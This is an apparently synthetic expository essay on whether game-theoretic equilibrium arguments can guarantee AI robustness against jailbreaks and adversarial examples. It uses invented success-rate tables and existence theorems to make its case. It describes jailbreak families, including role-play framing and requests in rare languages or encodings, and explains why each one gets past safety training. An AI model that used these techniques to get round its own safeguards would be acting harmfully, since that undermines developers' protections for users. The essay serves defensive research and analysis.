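# Abrupt changes in which attacks work, and the limits of equilibrium arguments for AI robustness

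## Attackers, defenders and the equilibrium argument for robustness

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning system to keep behaving as its developer intended when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. In 2004, researchers showed that spam filters lacked it. Interest grew after 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute inputs that fool neural networks, and the field now covers chatbots as well as classifiers. Some researchers use game theory to treat attacker and defender as two players. They look for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies that neither player would want to change, and conclude that there is a limit to how well even the best attack can do against such a defender.

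### Attacks and how to score them

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a trained model misclassify or misbehave. One of its examples is a printed pair of eyeglass frames that makes a face-recognition system mistake the wearer for somebody else, although any human still sees the same face. A jailbreak is a user's prompt meant to get round the restrictions on a model's output. Suppose a homework helper has instructions never to give the answer to a sum, but reveals it when a pupil asks for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer aloud.

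The pupil's trick belongs to the role-play family. An attack family is a group of attacks that exploit the same weakness, and Vassilev and colleagues sort hand-made jailbreaks by weakness. Role-play works because a model's training to follow instructions conflicts with its training to refuse. Encoded requests and requests in rare languages work because the model can read them, but its safety training never covered anything like them. A developer who fixes one of these weaknesses may not fix the other.

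An attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful requests, for which an attack produces the forbidden behaviour. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) treat a measured rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability is well defined only once someone specifies what counts as success, which requests the attacker makes and what resources the attacker has. Comparing two rates makes sense only if the underlying probabilities are comparable.

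Changing only the definition of success can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on 50 harmful requests against three small models whose weights anyone can download. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the reply contained no stock refusal phrase. It succeeded 2.7% of the time when another language model graded the replies for refusal, specificity and convincingness. On one of the three models, 31 of 50 replies only translated the request back into English. Translation ranked first of the eight attacks under the phrase test and last under grading, where persuasion ranked first with 52.7%.

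An attack's success rate also depends on the number of tries. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% after 90 tries. The attacker's best move is the attack with the highest success rate, so a new judge or a different limit on attempts can change the best move even if the model stays the same.

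### The game

In the simplest version the defender chooses a model, the attacker chooses an attack, and the payoff is the attack success rate. The attacker wants it high and the defender wants it low. One side's gain is exactly the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Take a developer with two candidate models and an attacker with two families, and let the success rates (invented here) be these:

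| | Role-play | Encoded requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% |
| Model B | 40% | 20% |

A best response is the move, or set of moves, that does best against what the other side is doing. The attacker's best response to model A is encoded requests, and to model B it is role-play. The developer's best response to role-play is A, and to encoded requests it is B. No pair of fixed choices is stable, because in every cell of the table one player would do better by switching. Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016) point out in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* that this is usual in attack detection. An attacker can evade a defender who sticks to one classifier, and a defender can be sure of catching an attacker who sticks to one attack.

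A single fixed choice is a pure strategy, and a random draw among several choices is a mixed strategy. If the developer answers a third of requests with A and two thirds with B, role-play and encoded requests each succeed 30% of the time. If the attacker flips a fair coin between the two families, the success rate is also 30%, whichever model answers. The developer can therefore guarantee a rate of at most 30% and the attacker a rate of at least 30%, so the value of the game is 30%. The two mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither side gains by changing only its own strategy.

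*Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (2021) contains a similar example, in which choosing between two classifiers by coin toss cuts the worst-case error from 1 to 3/4. The attacker has to push certain data points left or right without knowing which classifier the defender will use, and each push fools only one of the two. If the attacker always pushed the same way, the defender could reduce the error to 1/2 by using the classifier that push doesn't fool, so the attacker has to randomise too.

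A strategy's exploitability is how much more than the value a best-responding opponent gains against it. In the table, releasing B alone has an exploitability of 10 percentage points, since role-play then succeeds 40% of the time. The figure is 20 points for releasing A alone and 5 for an even split between the models. Training rarely reaches an exact equilibrium, so a more useful concept is the approximate equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain more than a stated small amount ε by switching. In a zero-sum game, no attack can then beat the value by more than 2ε. The attacker's current payoff exceeds the value by at most ε, because otherwise the defender could gain more than ε by switching to an equilibrium strategy, and the attacker can gain at most another ε by switching attacks.

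All this assumes that both sides move at the same time. In a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other responds after seeing the choice. With pure strategies, the order matters a lot. A developer who must release one model for attackers to study will choose B and concede 40%. An attacker who must commit to one family before the developer picks a model will choose encoded requests and get 20%. With mixed strategies, the order no longer matters. A developer who announces the one-third, two-thirds mixture still concedes only 30%, provided that the attacker cannot tell which model will take the request. An attacker who can tell gets 50% a third of the time and 40% otherwise, or about 43% on average, and the developer would have done better to release B alone.

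In research on chatbots, either side may move first. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) has the defender move first, blocking attacks in advance until no nearby change of strategy would help the attacker. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker moves first by rewriting a harmful request, and the defender replies. Training updates one of them while the other stays frozen.

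### The equilibrium argument

In its general form the argument consists of three separate claims.

1. Existence: the game between attacker and defender has an equilibrium.
2. Convergence: training reaches that equilibrium, or comes close to it.
3. Guarantee: at the equilibrium, no attack does better than the value.

In a zero-sum game, the guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of equilibrium, since an attack that beat the value would give the attacker a reason to change strategy. A classical theorem establishes existence when each side has finitely many options, but further assumptions are needed when either side has infinitely many. Convergence is a claim about a particular training method, and neither existence nor the guarantee is evidence for it.

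The guarantee covers only the attacks in the game. The table above has no column for requests in Zulu, so the 30% bound doesn't apply to them. The guarantee also depends on the game being zero-sum, an assumption that Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) reject for chatbots in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*. They argue that if the two sides' aims were exactly opposed, an attacker could win by making the model produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. They therefore give each side its own reward. At an equilibrium of such a game, the attacker can't increase its own reward by switching attacks, but the equilibrium may not limit the harm to the defender, because an attack that this attacker has no reason to use could do more damage.

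A realistic payoff has to include more than the attack's success rate, or the defender would win by refusing everything. Less extreme defenses can also worsen performance on ordinary inputs. In *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021) consider an image classifier whose accuracy on ordinary pictures drops from 95.2% to 87.3% after training against attacks. They calculate that the undefended version is the better choice as long as fewer than about 17% of the inputs are adversarial.

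The equilibrium argument attracts people mostly because the alternative is ordinary safety work, which Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) describe as a "reactive, disjoint loop" in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. Attackers exploit a fixed model and developers patch the weaknesses, which leaves the attackers with outdated methods and the developers still behind. Paulus and colleagues call it a cat-and-mouse game. Vassilev and colleagues describe the same history in image classifiers, where researchers kept publishing defences that stronger attacks then broke. An equilibrium would end the loop because its bound holds for every attack in the game, including those that nobody has tried. Liu and colleagues prove that, for chatbots, a defender at equilibrium answers every prompt safely, as judged by the reward model that scores the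 game. They concede that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

### A game with every attack listed

The finite game of Dritsoula and colleagues shows what such an analysis can deliver under good conditions. An unknown agent is an attacker with probability p and otherwise an ordinary user. The attacker picks an attack v from a finite list. The defender picks a classifier c, which flags some items on the list and lets the others pass. The attacker collects a reward R(v) and pays a penalty c_d if the classifier flags the attack:

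U_A(v, c) = R(v) − c_d · [1 if c flags v, otherwise 0]

The defender loses whatever the attacker gains, and also pays c_fa for each false alarm:

U_D(v, c) = −U_A(v, c) − ((1 − p)/p) · c_fa · (share of ordinary users whom c flags)

The two payoffs do not sum to zero because of the false alarms. But the false-alarm term depends only on the classifier, so adding it to the attacker's payoff does not change the attacker's preferences among attacks. This makes the game zero-sum and keeps the same equilibria. The new game has a value, and a linear program can solve it.

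The game has an equilibrium because it is finite. Dritsoula and colleagues compute the equilibrium instead of training towards it, and the computation is manageable. With n attacks there are 2^n possible classifiers, but they prove that the defender loses nothing by using only those that flag every attack above some level of reward, and there are at most n + 1 of these. Their algorithm then finds all the equilibria. The defender's equilibrium mixture maximises the defender's worst-case payoff, so it guarantees at least that payoff against any attacker, including one who runs an automated script.

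In their first worked example, the attacker hits a target between 0 and 100 times and earns 1 per hit. The attacker loses 120 if detected, and the defender loses 140 for each false alarm. One agent in five is an attacker, and ordinary users access the target about 20 times on average. In equilibrium, the defender never flags 23 hits or fewer, and raises the chance of a flag by 1/120 for each hit beyond that. Each extra hit then earns the attacker 1 but adds 120 × 1/120 = 1 in expected penalties, so every level from 23 to 100 has an expected payoff of exactly 23, and lower levels earn less. The attacker randomizes over the levels from 23 to 100, mostly in proportion to how often ordinary users reach them, so the defender has no threshold that separates the two groups with little loss. The defender's expected loss is about 25.5 per attacker, 23 from the attack and the rest from false alarms,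 and the attacker cannot raise it by choosing a different number of hits.

Their second example is closer to patching. A defender who has monitored only visits to a valuable server starts monitoring the share of failed connections too, and the attacker can choose from six attacks. The defender's payoff rises while the attacker is unaware of the change, then falls once the attacker finds out and adapts. When both sides know everything and play the new equilibrium, the defender has lost much of the gain but is still better off than at the start. A developer who tests a patch only against the older attacks measures the temporary gain.

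The analysis can reach these results because the game is small and both players know all the rewards and costs, how ordinary users behave, and every available attack. Dritsoula and colleagues acknowledge that the model does not fit even spam filtering, because their attacker keeps the reward after detection, whereas a spammer gains nothing from a blocked email.

Even in this game, when Dritsoula and colleagues gradually raise the cost of false alarms, the attacker's equilibrium payoff stays flat between sudden jumps, because the lowest attack level worth using changes one level at a time. The change is more abrupt in the game of Samsinger and colleagues, where the attacker either attacks or stays away. Attacking is worthwhile when the success rate exceeds a threshold: the sum of the cost of an attempt and the penalty for failure, divided by the sum of the reward for success and the penalty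 for failure. With a reward of 10, a cost of 1 and no penalty, the threshold is 10%, so the best response switches from never attacking at a success rate of 9.9% to always attacking at 10.1%.

Attackers of language models have far more than two options, and nobody has a complete list of them. A small update to a model or a new jailbreak can change the attacker's best move to a quite different one. Does the equilibrium argument still hold after such a change? If not, which of its claims fails: existence, convergence or the guarantee?

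## Three kinds of abrupt change in an attacker's best move

Whether the equilibrium argument still holds depends on why the best attack changed. In a switch of best attack, the success rates of two attack families cross, so the best attack changes from one family to the other even though both rates change smoothly. In a jump in success rate, a small change to the model makes one family much more or much less successful. A newly found family was always possible but missing from the set the defender considered, so it can appear without any change to the model. An invented example shows how each kind of change affects existence, convergence and the guarantee.

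### Two success rates that cross

Suppose a developer has a fixed budget for safety training, and spends a share t of it on attack family A and the rest on family B. Let the success rates, invented for this example, be:

A: 0.6 − 0.5t

B: 0.1 + 0.5t

The developer chooses t between 0 and 1, and the attacker chooses a family.

The example's opposite slopes have some precedent in image classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting a classifier must trade robustness to one type of altered image against robustness to another. In their experiments, models trained against several attacks at once were less robust to each attack than models trained against that attack alone. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) reports that training against an attack that warps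 the picture sometimes made models more vulnerable to other attacks. The example assumes that families of jailbreaks trade off in the same way, but they may not.

At t = 0.49, A succeeds at a rate of 0.355 and B at 0.345. At t = 0.51, the rates are swapped, so the attacker's best response changes from family A to family B. The worst-case rate (the higher of the two) is 0.355 at both points and 0.35 at t = 0.5, where the lines cross. An attacker who stayed with A at t = 0.51 would lose only 0.01 in success rate.

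No equilibrium has the attacker using a single family. If the attacker always used A, the developer would set t = 1, where A succeeds at 0.1, and the attacker would then gain by changing to B, which succeeds at 0.6. If the attacker always used B, the developer would set t = 0 and the attacker would change to A. But t = 0.5 against an even mix of A and B is an equilibrium. The even mix succeeds at

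½(0.6 − 0.5t) + ½(0.1 + 0.5t) = 0.35

whatever t is, so the developer gains nothing by moving t. At t = 0.5 both families succeed at 0.35, so the attacker gains nothing by changing the mix. The value of the game is 0.35, and the developer can secure it without any random draw. The equilibrium lies exactly where the best attack switches, so the switch does no damage to existence or to the guarantee.

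It does make convergence harder. If each side in turn plays its best response to the other's last move, t alternates between 1 and 0 forever. Smaller steps can also fail. *Adversarial training* usually finds a worst-case input for the current model, then adjusts the model to reduce its loss, the measure of error, on that input. A corollary in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) implies that a small enough adjustment of this kind also reduces the worst-case loss. Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues showed in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023) that such an adjustment can instead increase the worst-case loss.

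The invented game is a counterexample too. At t = 0.5, A is one of the attacker's two best attacks. Raising t to 0.6 makes A less successful but raises B's success to 0.4, so the worst case gets worse. The right adjustment depends on all the attacks that tie for best, as *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) explains in its account of the result. Training that approaches a mixed equilibrium also approaches such a tie, because an attacker at equilibrium mixes only families that do equally well.

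### Berge's maximum theorem

The game with A and B is a simple case of a theorem that the mathematician Claude Berge proved in 1959. Let u(t, a) be the success rate of attack a against the model with setting t, and let Φ(t) be the set of attacks available there. Define the best achievable payoff and the set of best attacks as

v(t) = max of u(t, a) over all a in Φ(t)

S(t) = all a in Φ(t) for which u(t, a) = v(t)

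*Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) reproduces the usual statement of the theorem before extending it. If the payoff u is continuous, and the set Φ(t) is compact and varies continuously with t, then v is continuous and S is upper semicontinuous. A set of numbers is compact if it is bounded and includes its end points, and any finite list of attacks is compact.

Upper semicontinuity is weaker than continuity. It means that if one attack is best as t approaches a limit, that attack is still among the best at the limit. In the example, S(t) contains only A below 0.5, both families at 0.5, and only B above 0.5. A is best at every setting below 0.5, so it must still be among the best at 0.5. The theorem also allows B to be a best attack at 0.5 even though it isn't one at any lower setting.

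With a finite list of attacks, v is continuous because the highest success rate can't change by more than the largest change in any one family's rate. The same bound applies to measurement errors. If a developer measures both rates to within 0.02, the measured worst case is also correct to within 0.02, but the developer may get the order of A and B wrong anywhere between t = 0.46 and t = 0.54. *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping* (2026) studies the general problem, in which the payoffs and the set of available choices are both approximations.

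The theorem guarantees continuity only for the payoff of the player who is choosing, a limitation that matters for chatbots. In a zero-sum game, the defender's loss equals the attacker's gain, so it is continuous too. In other games, the defender's loss may jump. At the 10% threshold in the game of Samsinger and colleagues, the attacker's expected profit is zero with or without an attack, so the profit is continuous, but the defender's losses start abruptly when the attacks do.

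### A family whose success rate jumps

Now add a third family, C, which succeeds at 0.8 when t is at most 0.7 and at 0.05 when t is above 0.7.

| t | A | B | C | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.100 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.5 | 0.350 | 0.350 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.7 | 0.250 | 0.450 | 0.800 | 0.800 |
| 0.71 | 0.245 | 0.455 | 0.050 | 0.455 |
| 0.8 | 0.200 | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.600 | 0.050 | 0.600 |

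At the old choice, t = 0.5, the attacker now succeeds at a rate of 0.8. The developer has to set t above 0.7, where B is the best attack and succeeds at a rate of 0.1 + 0.5t. That rate is 0.455 at t = 0.71 and 0.4505 at t = 0.701. It approaches 0.45 as t falls toward 0.7 but never reaches it, because C still works at t = 0.7. Every setting above 0.7 is slightly worse than one closer to 0.7, so no fixed model is optimal.

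Berge's theorem does not apply, because C's success rate is not continuous, but a one-sided version does. *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization* (2025), a text on problems in which a leader moves and a follower responds, states as the first of two forms of the theorem that if the payoff is upper semicontinuous, so is the best achievable payoff. A rate is upper semicontinuous if its value at every point is at least as high as the values it approaches from either side. The worst-case rate has this property at 0.7, where it is 0.8, although it is close to 0.45 just above 0.7. This ensures that a maximum exists, but the developer is looking for a minimum, which needs the opposite property.

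The missing optimum matters little in practice. At t = 0.701 the developer is within 0.0005 of the limit, and if C failed at exactly t = 0.7, that setting would be optimal. The bigger problems are that the best fixed models now have a worst case of about 0.45 instead of 0.35, and that they all lie close to the point where the worst case jumps. An update that moved t from 0.701 to 0.699 would raise the worst case from 0.45 to 0.8.

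A random draw removes the extra cost. Let the developer use t = 0.8 with probability 0.625 and t = 0 with probability 0.375. The average of t is then 0.5, and since A and B depend on t in a straight line, both succeed at 0.35 on average. C succeeds at

0.625 × 0.05 + 0.375 × 0.8 ≈ 0.331

so the worst case is back to 0.35. The developer can't do better, because an even mix of A and B still succeeds at 0.35 against every t. That mix and the developer's draw form an equilibrium, and the value of the game is what it was before C was added. The jump has removed the best fixed model but has left a mixed equilibrium in place. Randomised classifiers rely on the same idea.

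This result depends on where C stops working. If C worked up to t = 0.9 instead of 0.7, the developer could choose t at random to bring the worst case as close to 0.3625 as they liked, but could never reach it, so the game would have no exact equilibrium even in mixed strategies. Kakutani, Glicksberg and later mathematicians found conditions that exclude such cases.

The bound of 0.35 also assumes that each attacker has one try and can't see the draw. If the developer draws a new t for every attempt, an attacker who tries A twice has a 1 − 0.65², or about 0.58, chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer draws once per user and keeps the result, the attacker can learn about t from the first attempt. An attacker for whom C fails is probably facing t = 0.8, where B works well, and trying C and then B succeeds with probability of about 0.64. An attacker who sees the draw uses C against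 t = 0 and B against t = 0.8, and succeeds with probability 0.61 on average. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for computer networks, between attackers who see the defender's choice before acting, attackers who learn how often the defender makes each choice, and attackers who learn nothing. An attacker with one try who knows the frequencies, here 0.625 and 0.375, still can't beat 0.35.

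### A family that the defender left out

Suppose instead that C was possible from the start but nobody had thought of it. The developer lists A and B, solves the game, sets t = 0.5 and announces a worst-case attack success rate of 0.35. Tests confirm that both known families succeed at that rate. The developer has found the correct equilibrium for the game with A and B, and no attack in that game does better than 0.35. Then someone finds C, which succeeds at 0.8 against the same model. The exploitability of t = 0.5 is zero in the game the developer solved, but 0.45 in the full game that includes C, the difference between 0.8 and the value of 0.35.

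The announced bound can be wrong even when success rates are continuous. Suppose C is replaced with a family D that succeeds at rate 0.7 for every t. D's success rate has no jump, Berge's theorem applies to the full game, and an exact equilibrium exists. The bound is still wrong by half, and this time the developer can't restore it by choosing another t or drawing t at random.

Knowing only that the best attack changed after an update isn't enough to tell which of these events took place. Running the new best attack on the old model would help. In a switch of best attack, the new attack does nearly as well on the old model as the old favourite did. B at t = 0.49 is an example. After an upward jump in success rate, the new attack does badly on the old model. For example, an update from t = 0.71 to t = 0.69 raises C's success rate from 0.05 to 0.8. If the new attack comes from a newly found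 family, it clearly beats the old favourite on the old model too, so the update did not create the weakness. The comparison needs the same success criterion and the same number of tries on both models.

### Games with unawareness

Game theorists have studied players who don't consider some of the possible moves. *Awareness*, a survey by Schipper (2014), defines unawareness as a lack of conception, as opposed to a lack of information. A developer who doesn't know whether the next attacker will use A or B lacks information and can deal with that by giving each a probability, but can't give a probability to C without ever having thought of it.

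Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, give an example in which player A can either end the game, so that both players get 1, or pass the move to player B. One of B's two replies leaves A with 0, and the other leaves A better off than ending the game would. In one Nash equilibrium, A passes and B makes the reply that is better for A. But if A is unaware of that reply, A expects 0 from passing and ends the game, so the equilibrium predicts the wrong behaviour. Halpern and Rêgo therefore define a generalised Nash equilibrium, which gives each player a separate strategy for each game that the player might believe is the real one. Each strategy has to be a best response within that game. They prove that every game with awareness, as they define it, has such an equilibrium.

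The existence of an equilibrium does not guarantee robustness. Suppose a developer knows only A and B, while the attacker also knows C. Setting t = 0.5 is optimal in the game as the developer understands it, and C is the attacker's best response in the full game. These choices form a generalised equilibrium, even though the attack success rate is 0.8.

It may also matter what each side believes about the other's awareness. *Games with Unawareness* (Feinberg, 2020) models a game as a collection of ordinary games, with one for how each player sees the situation, one for how each thinks the other sees it, and so on. In one example, Alice has a third action that she thinks is secret, but Bob knows about it and knows that she thinks it is secret. Alice expects Bob to play the equilibrium of the smaller game and uses her secret action to exploit him, which Bob anticipates. Although both players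 know every available action, they end up with payoffs of 0 and 1, when the only equilibrium of the full game would have given them 2 each. This example is not zero-sum, so it doesn't carry over directly to the game with A, B and C. But attackers do have reasons to keep a new jailbreak quiet, and developers may know more about it than the attackers think. Security researchers also use hypergames, another model of players with different views of the same game. *Cyber Deception against Zero-day Attacks* (2023) cites work that applies them to how a defender's deception can manipulate an attacker's beliefs.

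The usual argument for expecting an equilibrium is that players reach it by learning from repeated play. Schipper (2021), in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness*, argues that this can't work in general when players are unaware of some moves, because playing the game may reveal them. In his main example, a manager can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of two things the agent might do, and would rather delegate in either case. The agent also has a third option, unknown to her, that gives him 10 and her nothing. She delegates, he takes it, and next time she does the job herself. Schipper calls such a game "self-destroying". He distinguishes learning, which rules out possibilities, from discovery, which adds possibilities the player had not conceived of. The first use of C against t = 0.5 is a discovery in this sense. Afterwards the developer faces a different game,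 in which the old equilibrium may no longer be an equilibrium.

Schipper proves that for any finite game of this type, some process of rational play and discovery leads to a version of the game in which rational play reveals nothing new. This version, which he calls self-confirming, has an equilibrium that players could reach by learning, but they may still be unaware of some moves. In his second example, one player never discovers what the other can do in reply, because he would have to choose an inferior action to find out. A long period without new jailbreaks could have a similar cause. If attackers are satisfied with the families they have, they have little reason to look for another, and the developer's list may be as incomplete as before.

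A developer may suspect that the list is incomplete. Halpern and Rêgo model this with a "virtual move", which stands for something the other player might do that the first player can't describe. The first player gives it an estimated payoff, much as a chess program evaluates a position without searching to the end of the game. In the invented example, suppose the developer must choose a fixed t and gives probability r to the attacker having a family like C. The attacker's expected success rate is 0.35 + 0.45r at t = 0.5 and about 0.45 just above t = 0.7, so the higher setting is better for the developer once r exceeds about 22%. A developer who could randomise would not need to estimate r, because drawing t = 0.8 or t = 0 as before gives a worst-case success rate of 0.35 whether or not the attacker has C. But the developer has to know where C stops working to choose that draw.

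Lanier and Vorobeychik (2025), in *CyGym*, apply a related idea to zero-day exploits, attacks on software flaws that the defender doesn't yet know about. They point out that zero-days violate the standard assumption in security games that each side knows all the other's actions. In their model, both sides know a probability distribution over all possible exploits, but only the attacker knows which exploit he has. Once he uses it, the defender knows about it too. They simulated an attack on a small computer network, giving the attacker one known exploit and one drawn from a set of possible zero-days. With the number of flaws in the network held constant, a defender who knew one of the possible zero-days in advance always did better. The advantage was largest when the set was small, since the defender was then more likely to know the one the attacker had.

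The distribution turns unawareness into ordinary uncertainty, and the game again has a standard kind of equilibrium. Such a distribution is fairly reasonable for software, because Lanier and Vorobeychik can describe an exploit by the operating system, application and versions it affects, and draw examples from a public database of vulnerabilities. A chatbot developer can catalogue known jailbreaks but has no comparable description of all the possible ones, so any probability for an unknown family, and any estimate of its success rate, is largely a guess.

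## Existence theorems and the continuity they assume

Most theorems about the existence of equilibria assume that payoffs are continuous, but they don't require the same of best responses. When an update changes the best attack from one family to another, the attacker's best response jumps while the payoffs stay continuous, so the switch can't remove a mixed equilibrium by itself. An equilibrium can fail to exist if the payoffs jump, a strategy set isn't compact, or the players can't randomize.

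### Finite lists of choices

The oldest of these theorems is John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, restates it for a bilinear function on two finite-dimensional simplices. In a game, each simplex is the set of all mixed strategies over a finite list. "Bilinear" means that the expected payoff is a straight-line function of either side's probabilities while the other side's stay fixed. The conclusion is that

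max over attack mixtures of (min over model mixtures) = min over model mixtures of (max over attack mixtures)

where the quantity inside is the expected success rate. The game therefore has a value, and each side has a mixture that guarantees it. The individual success rates can be anything. Two nearly identical models may concede 0% and 100% to the same attack, because the theorem only uses the fact that an average varies continuously with its weights.

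Nash's *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (1950) covers games with any number of players and payoffs that need not sum to zero, and its proof takes less than a page. The proof relies on a fixed-point theorem that Shizuo Kakutani published in 1941. The theorem concerns a rule that assigns to each point of a compact, convex set in ordinary space a non-empty convex subset of that set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. If the rule has a closed graph, some point belongs to its own subset. A closed graph means that if P₁, P₂, … approach P, and Q₁, Q₂, … approach Q, and each Qₙ is in the subset for Pₙ, then Q is in the subset for P.

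Nash's rule assigns to each combination of strategies the set of all best responses to it, so a combination that belongs to its own set is an equilibrium. These sets are convex because if two attacks are both best, every mixture of them is too. The proof uses continuity only to show that the rule has a closed graph. If Pₙ converges to P, Qₙ converges to Q, and every Qₙ does at least as well against Pₙ as some alternative R, then continuity of the payoffs implies that Q does at least as well against P as R does.

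This argument does not require the best response to change continuously. In the earlier game with two candidate models, if model A answers with probability p and model B otherwise, role-play succeeds 40 − 30p per cent of the time and encoded requests succeed 20 + 30p per cent of the time. The attacker's best response is role-play when p is below 1/3, encoded requests when p is above 1/3, and any mixture of the two when p is exactly 1/3. If we plot the attacker's probability of role-play against p, the line stays at 1 until p = 1/3, drops vertically to 0, and stays there. The vertical segment is the set of best responses at p = 1/3, which is convex, as Kakutani's theorem requires. The developer's best-response line crosses this segment at its midpoint, which is the equilibrium.

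Without random draws, only the two ends of the vertical piece remain. Two separate points don't form a convex set, so Kakutani's theorem no longer applies. The game again has no stable pair of fixed choices, even though every success rate is unchanged.

### Infinitely many choices

Many models of robustness let a player choose from a continuum, such as all settings of a network's weights or all small changes to an image. Glicksberg (1952), in *A Further Generalization of the Kakutani Fixed Point Theorem*, proved that a mixed equilibrium exists if each player's set of pure strategies is compact and the payoffs are continuous. Mixed strategies over a continuum form an infinite-dimensional set, so he first had to extend Kakutani's theorem. He approximated the set to within some tolerance by the convex hull of finitely many of its points, applied Kakutani's theorem to that hull, and let the tolerance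 shrink to zero.

Continuity again gives the closed graph. Here, two mixed strategies count as close if continuous functions have nearly the same average under both. Close strategies therefore have close expected payoffs when the payoff is continuous, but they may not when it jumps. For example, the invented family C works well at t = 0.7 but almost always fails at settings arbitrarily close to it. *All Games Have Equilibria* (Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, 2026) traces the difficulties with discontinuous games to this mismatch between close strategies and their payoffs.

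Some jumps in the payoff do little harm. Khan and colleagues cite a 1950 result of Glicksberg's about zero-sum games in which the maximiser's payoff is only upper semicontinuous. Such games can have an approximate equilibrium for every ε above zero without having an exact one, as in the variant where C works up to t = 0.9. For a claim about robustness, an approximate equilibrium with a tiny ε is as good as an exact one.

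The existence theorems assume compact strategy sets as well as continuous payoffs. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* (Aspect and Ewerhart, 2026) describes a game, published by Abraham Wald in 1945, in which each player names a positive integer and the higher number wins. Any mixed strategy puts almost all its probability below some number N, so an opponent who knows the mixture can name N and almost always win. Whichever player commits first is at this disadvantage, so the game has no value. An arms race has the same form if the side with more computing power wins and either side can always buy more. If spending is capped, the game has an equilibrium in which both sides spend the maximum.

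### Equilibria without random draws

A developer who has to release one fixed model would prefer a theorem about pure strategies, which are fixed choices, and Sion proved one. Kindler and Trost (1989), in *Minimax Theorems for Interval Spaces*, state it for compact convex sets of choices. The payoff has to be upper semicontinuous and quasiconcave in the maximiser's choice, and lower semicontinuous and quasiconvex in the minimiser's. Along any straight line, a quasiconvex function can fall and then rise, but not rise and then fall. Reny (2020) notes in a survey, *Nash Equilibrium in Discontinuous Games*, that the game has an equilibrium in pure strategies under these conditions.

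The theorem explains why the developer with two families, A and B, didn't need a random draw. Both success rates were straight lines in t, so every mixture of them was also a straight line, and therefore quasiconvex. The condition fails when C is added, because the success rate of an even mix of B and C rises with t, drops at 0.7 and rises again. The weights of a neural network generally don't satisfy the condition either.

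Reny also reproduces Sion's example of a game that has no equilibrium in fixed choices because one condition fails at a single point. Player 1 picks x and player 2 picks y, both between 0 and 1. Player 1 gets 1 if x = 0 and y ≤ 1/2, or if x = 1 and y > 1/2, and otherwise gets 0. Whoever sees the other's number before choosing wins, so no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. The only condition that fails is lower semicontinuity in y, and only at x = 0, y = 1/2, where the payoff is 1 but drops to 0 for any larger y.

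Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to zero with any y up to 1/2 when x = 1, and with any y above 1/2 when x = 0. Together these two sets of y cover the whole interval, so if both included their end points they would overlap, and any y in the overlap would hold player 1's payoff to zero whatever x was. Lower semicontinuity would guarantee the end points, but it fails here, and the second set excludes 1/2.

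Randomizing solves the problem in this case. If player 1 tosses a coin to choose between 0 and 1, the expected payoff is 1/2 whatever y is. If player 2 does the same, player 1 can't expect more than 1/2.

### Sion and Wolfe's game without a value

A year earlier, in *On a game without a value* (1957), Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe had shown that jumps can remove mixed equilibria as well. Call the maximiser the attacker, who picks x between 0 and 1, and the minimiser the defender, who picks y in the same range. The attacker's payoff is

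K(x, y) = 1 if y < x or y > x + 1/2

K(x, y) = 0 if y = x or y = x + 1/2

K(x, y) = −1 if x < y < x + 1/2

Khan and colleagues explain it as a military contest. Each side divides one unit of force between two battlefields. One side sends x to the first battlefield and the other sends y. The defender already has half a unit at the second. The larger force wins each battlefield.

The attacker can guarantee an average score of at least 1/3 by choosing x = 0, 1/2 or 1 with equal probability. If y is strictly between 0 and 1/2, x = 0 scores −1 and the other two choices score 1 each, so the average is 1/3. The average is also 1/3 for every larger y, and it is 2/3 at y = 0.

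The defender can keep the attacker's expected payoff at or below 3/7 by choosing 1/4, 1/2 and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The attacker's expected payoff is then (−1 + 0 + 4)/7 = 3/7 at x = 0, (1 − 2 + 4)/7 = 3/7 at any x strictly between 1/4 and 1/2, and (1 + 2 + 0)/7 = 3/7 at x = 1. It is lower at every other x.

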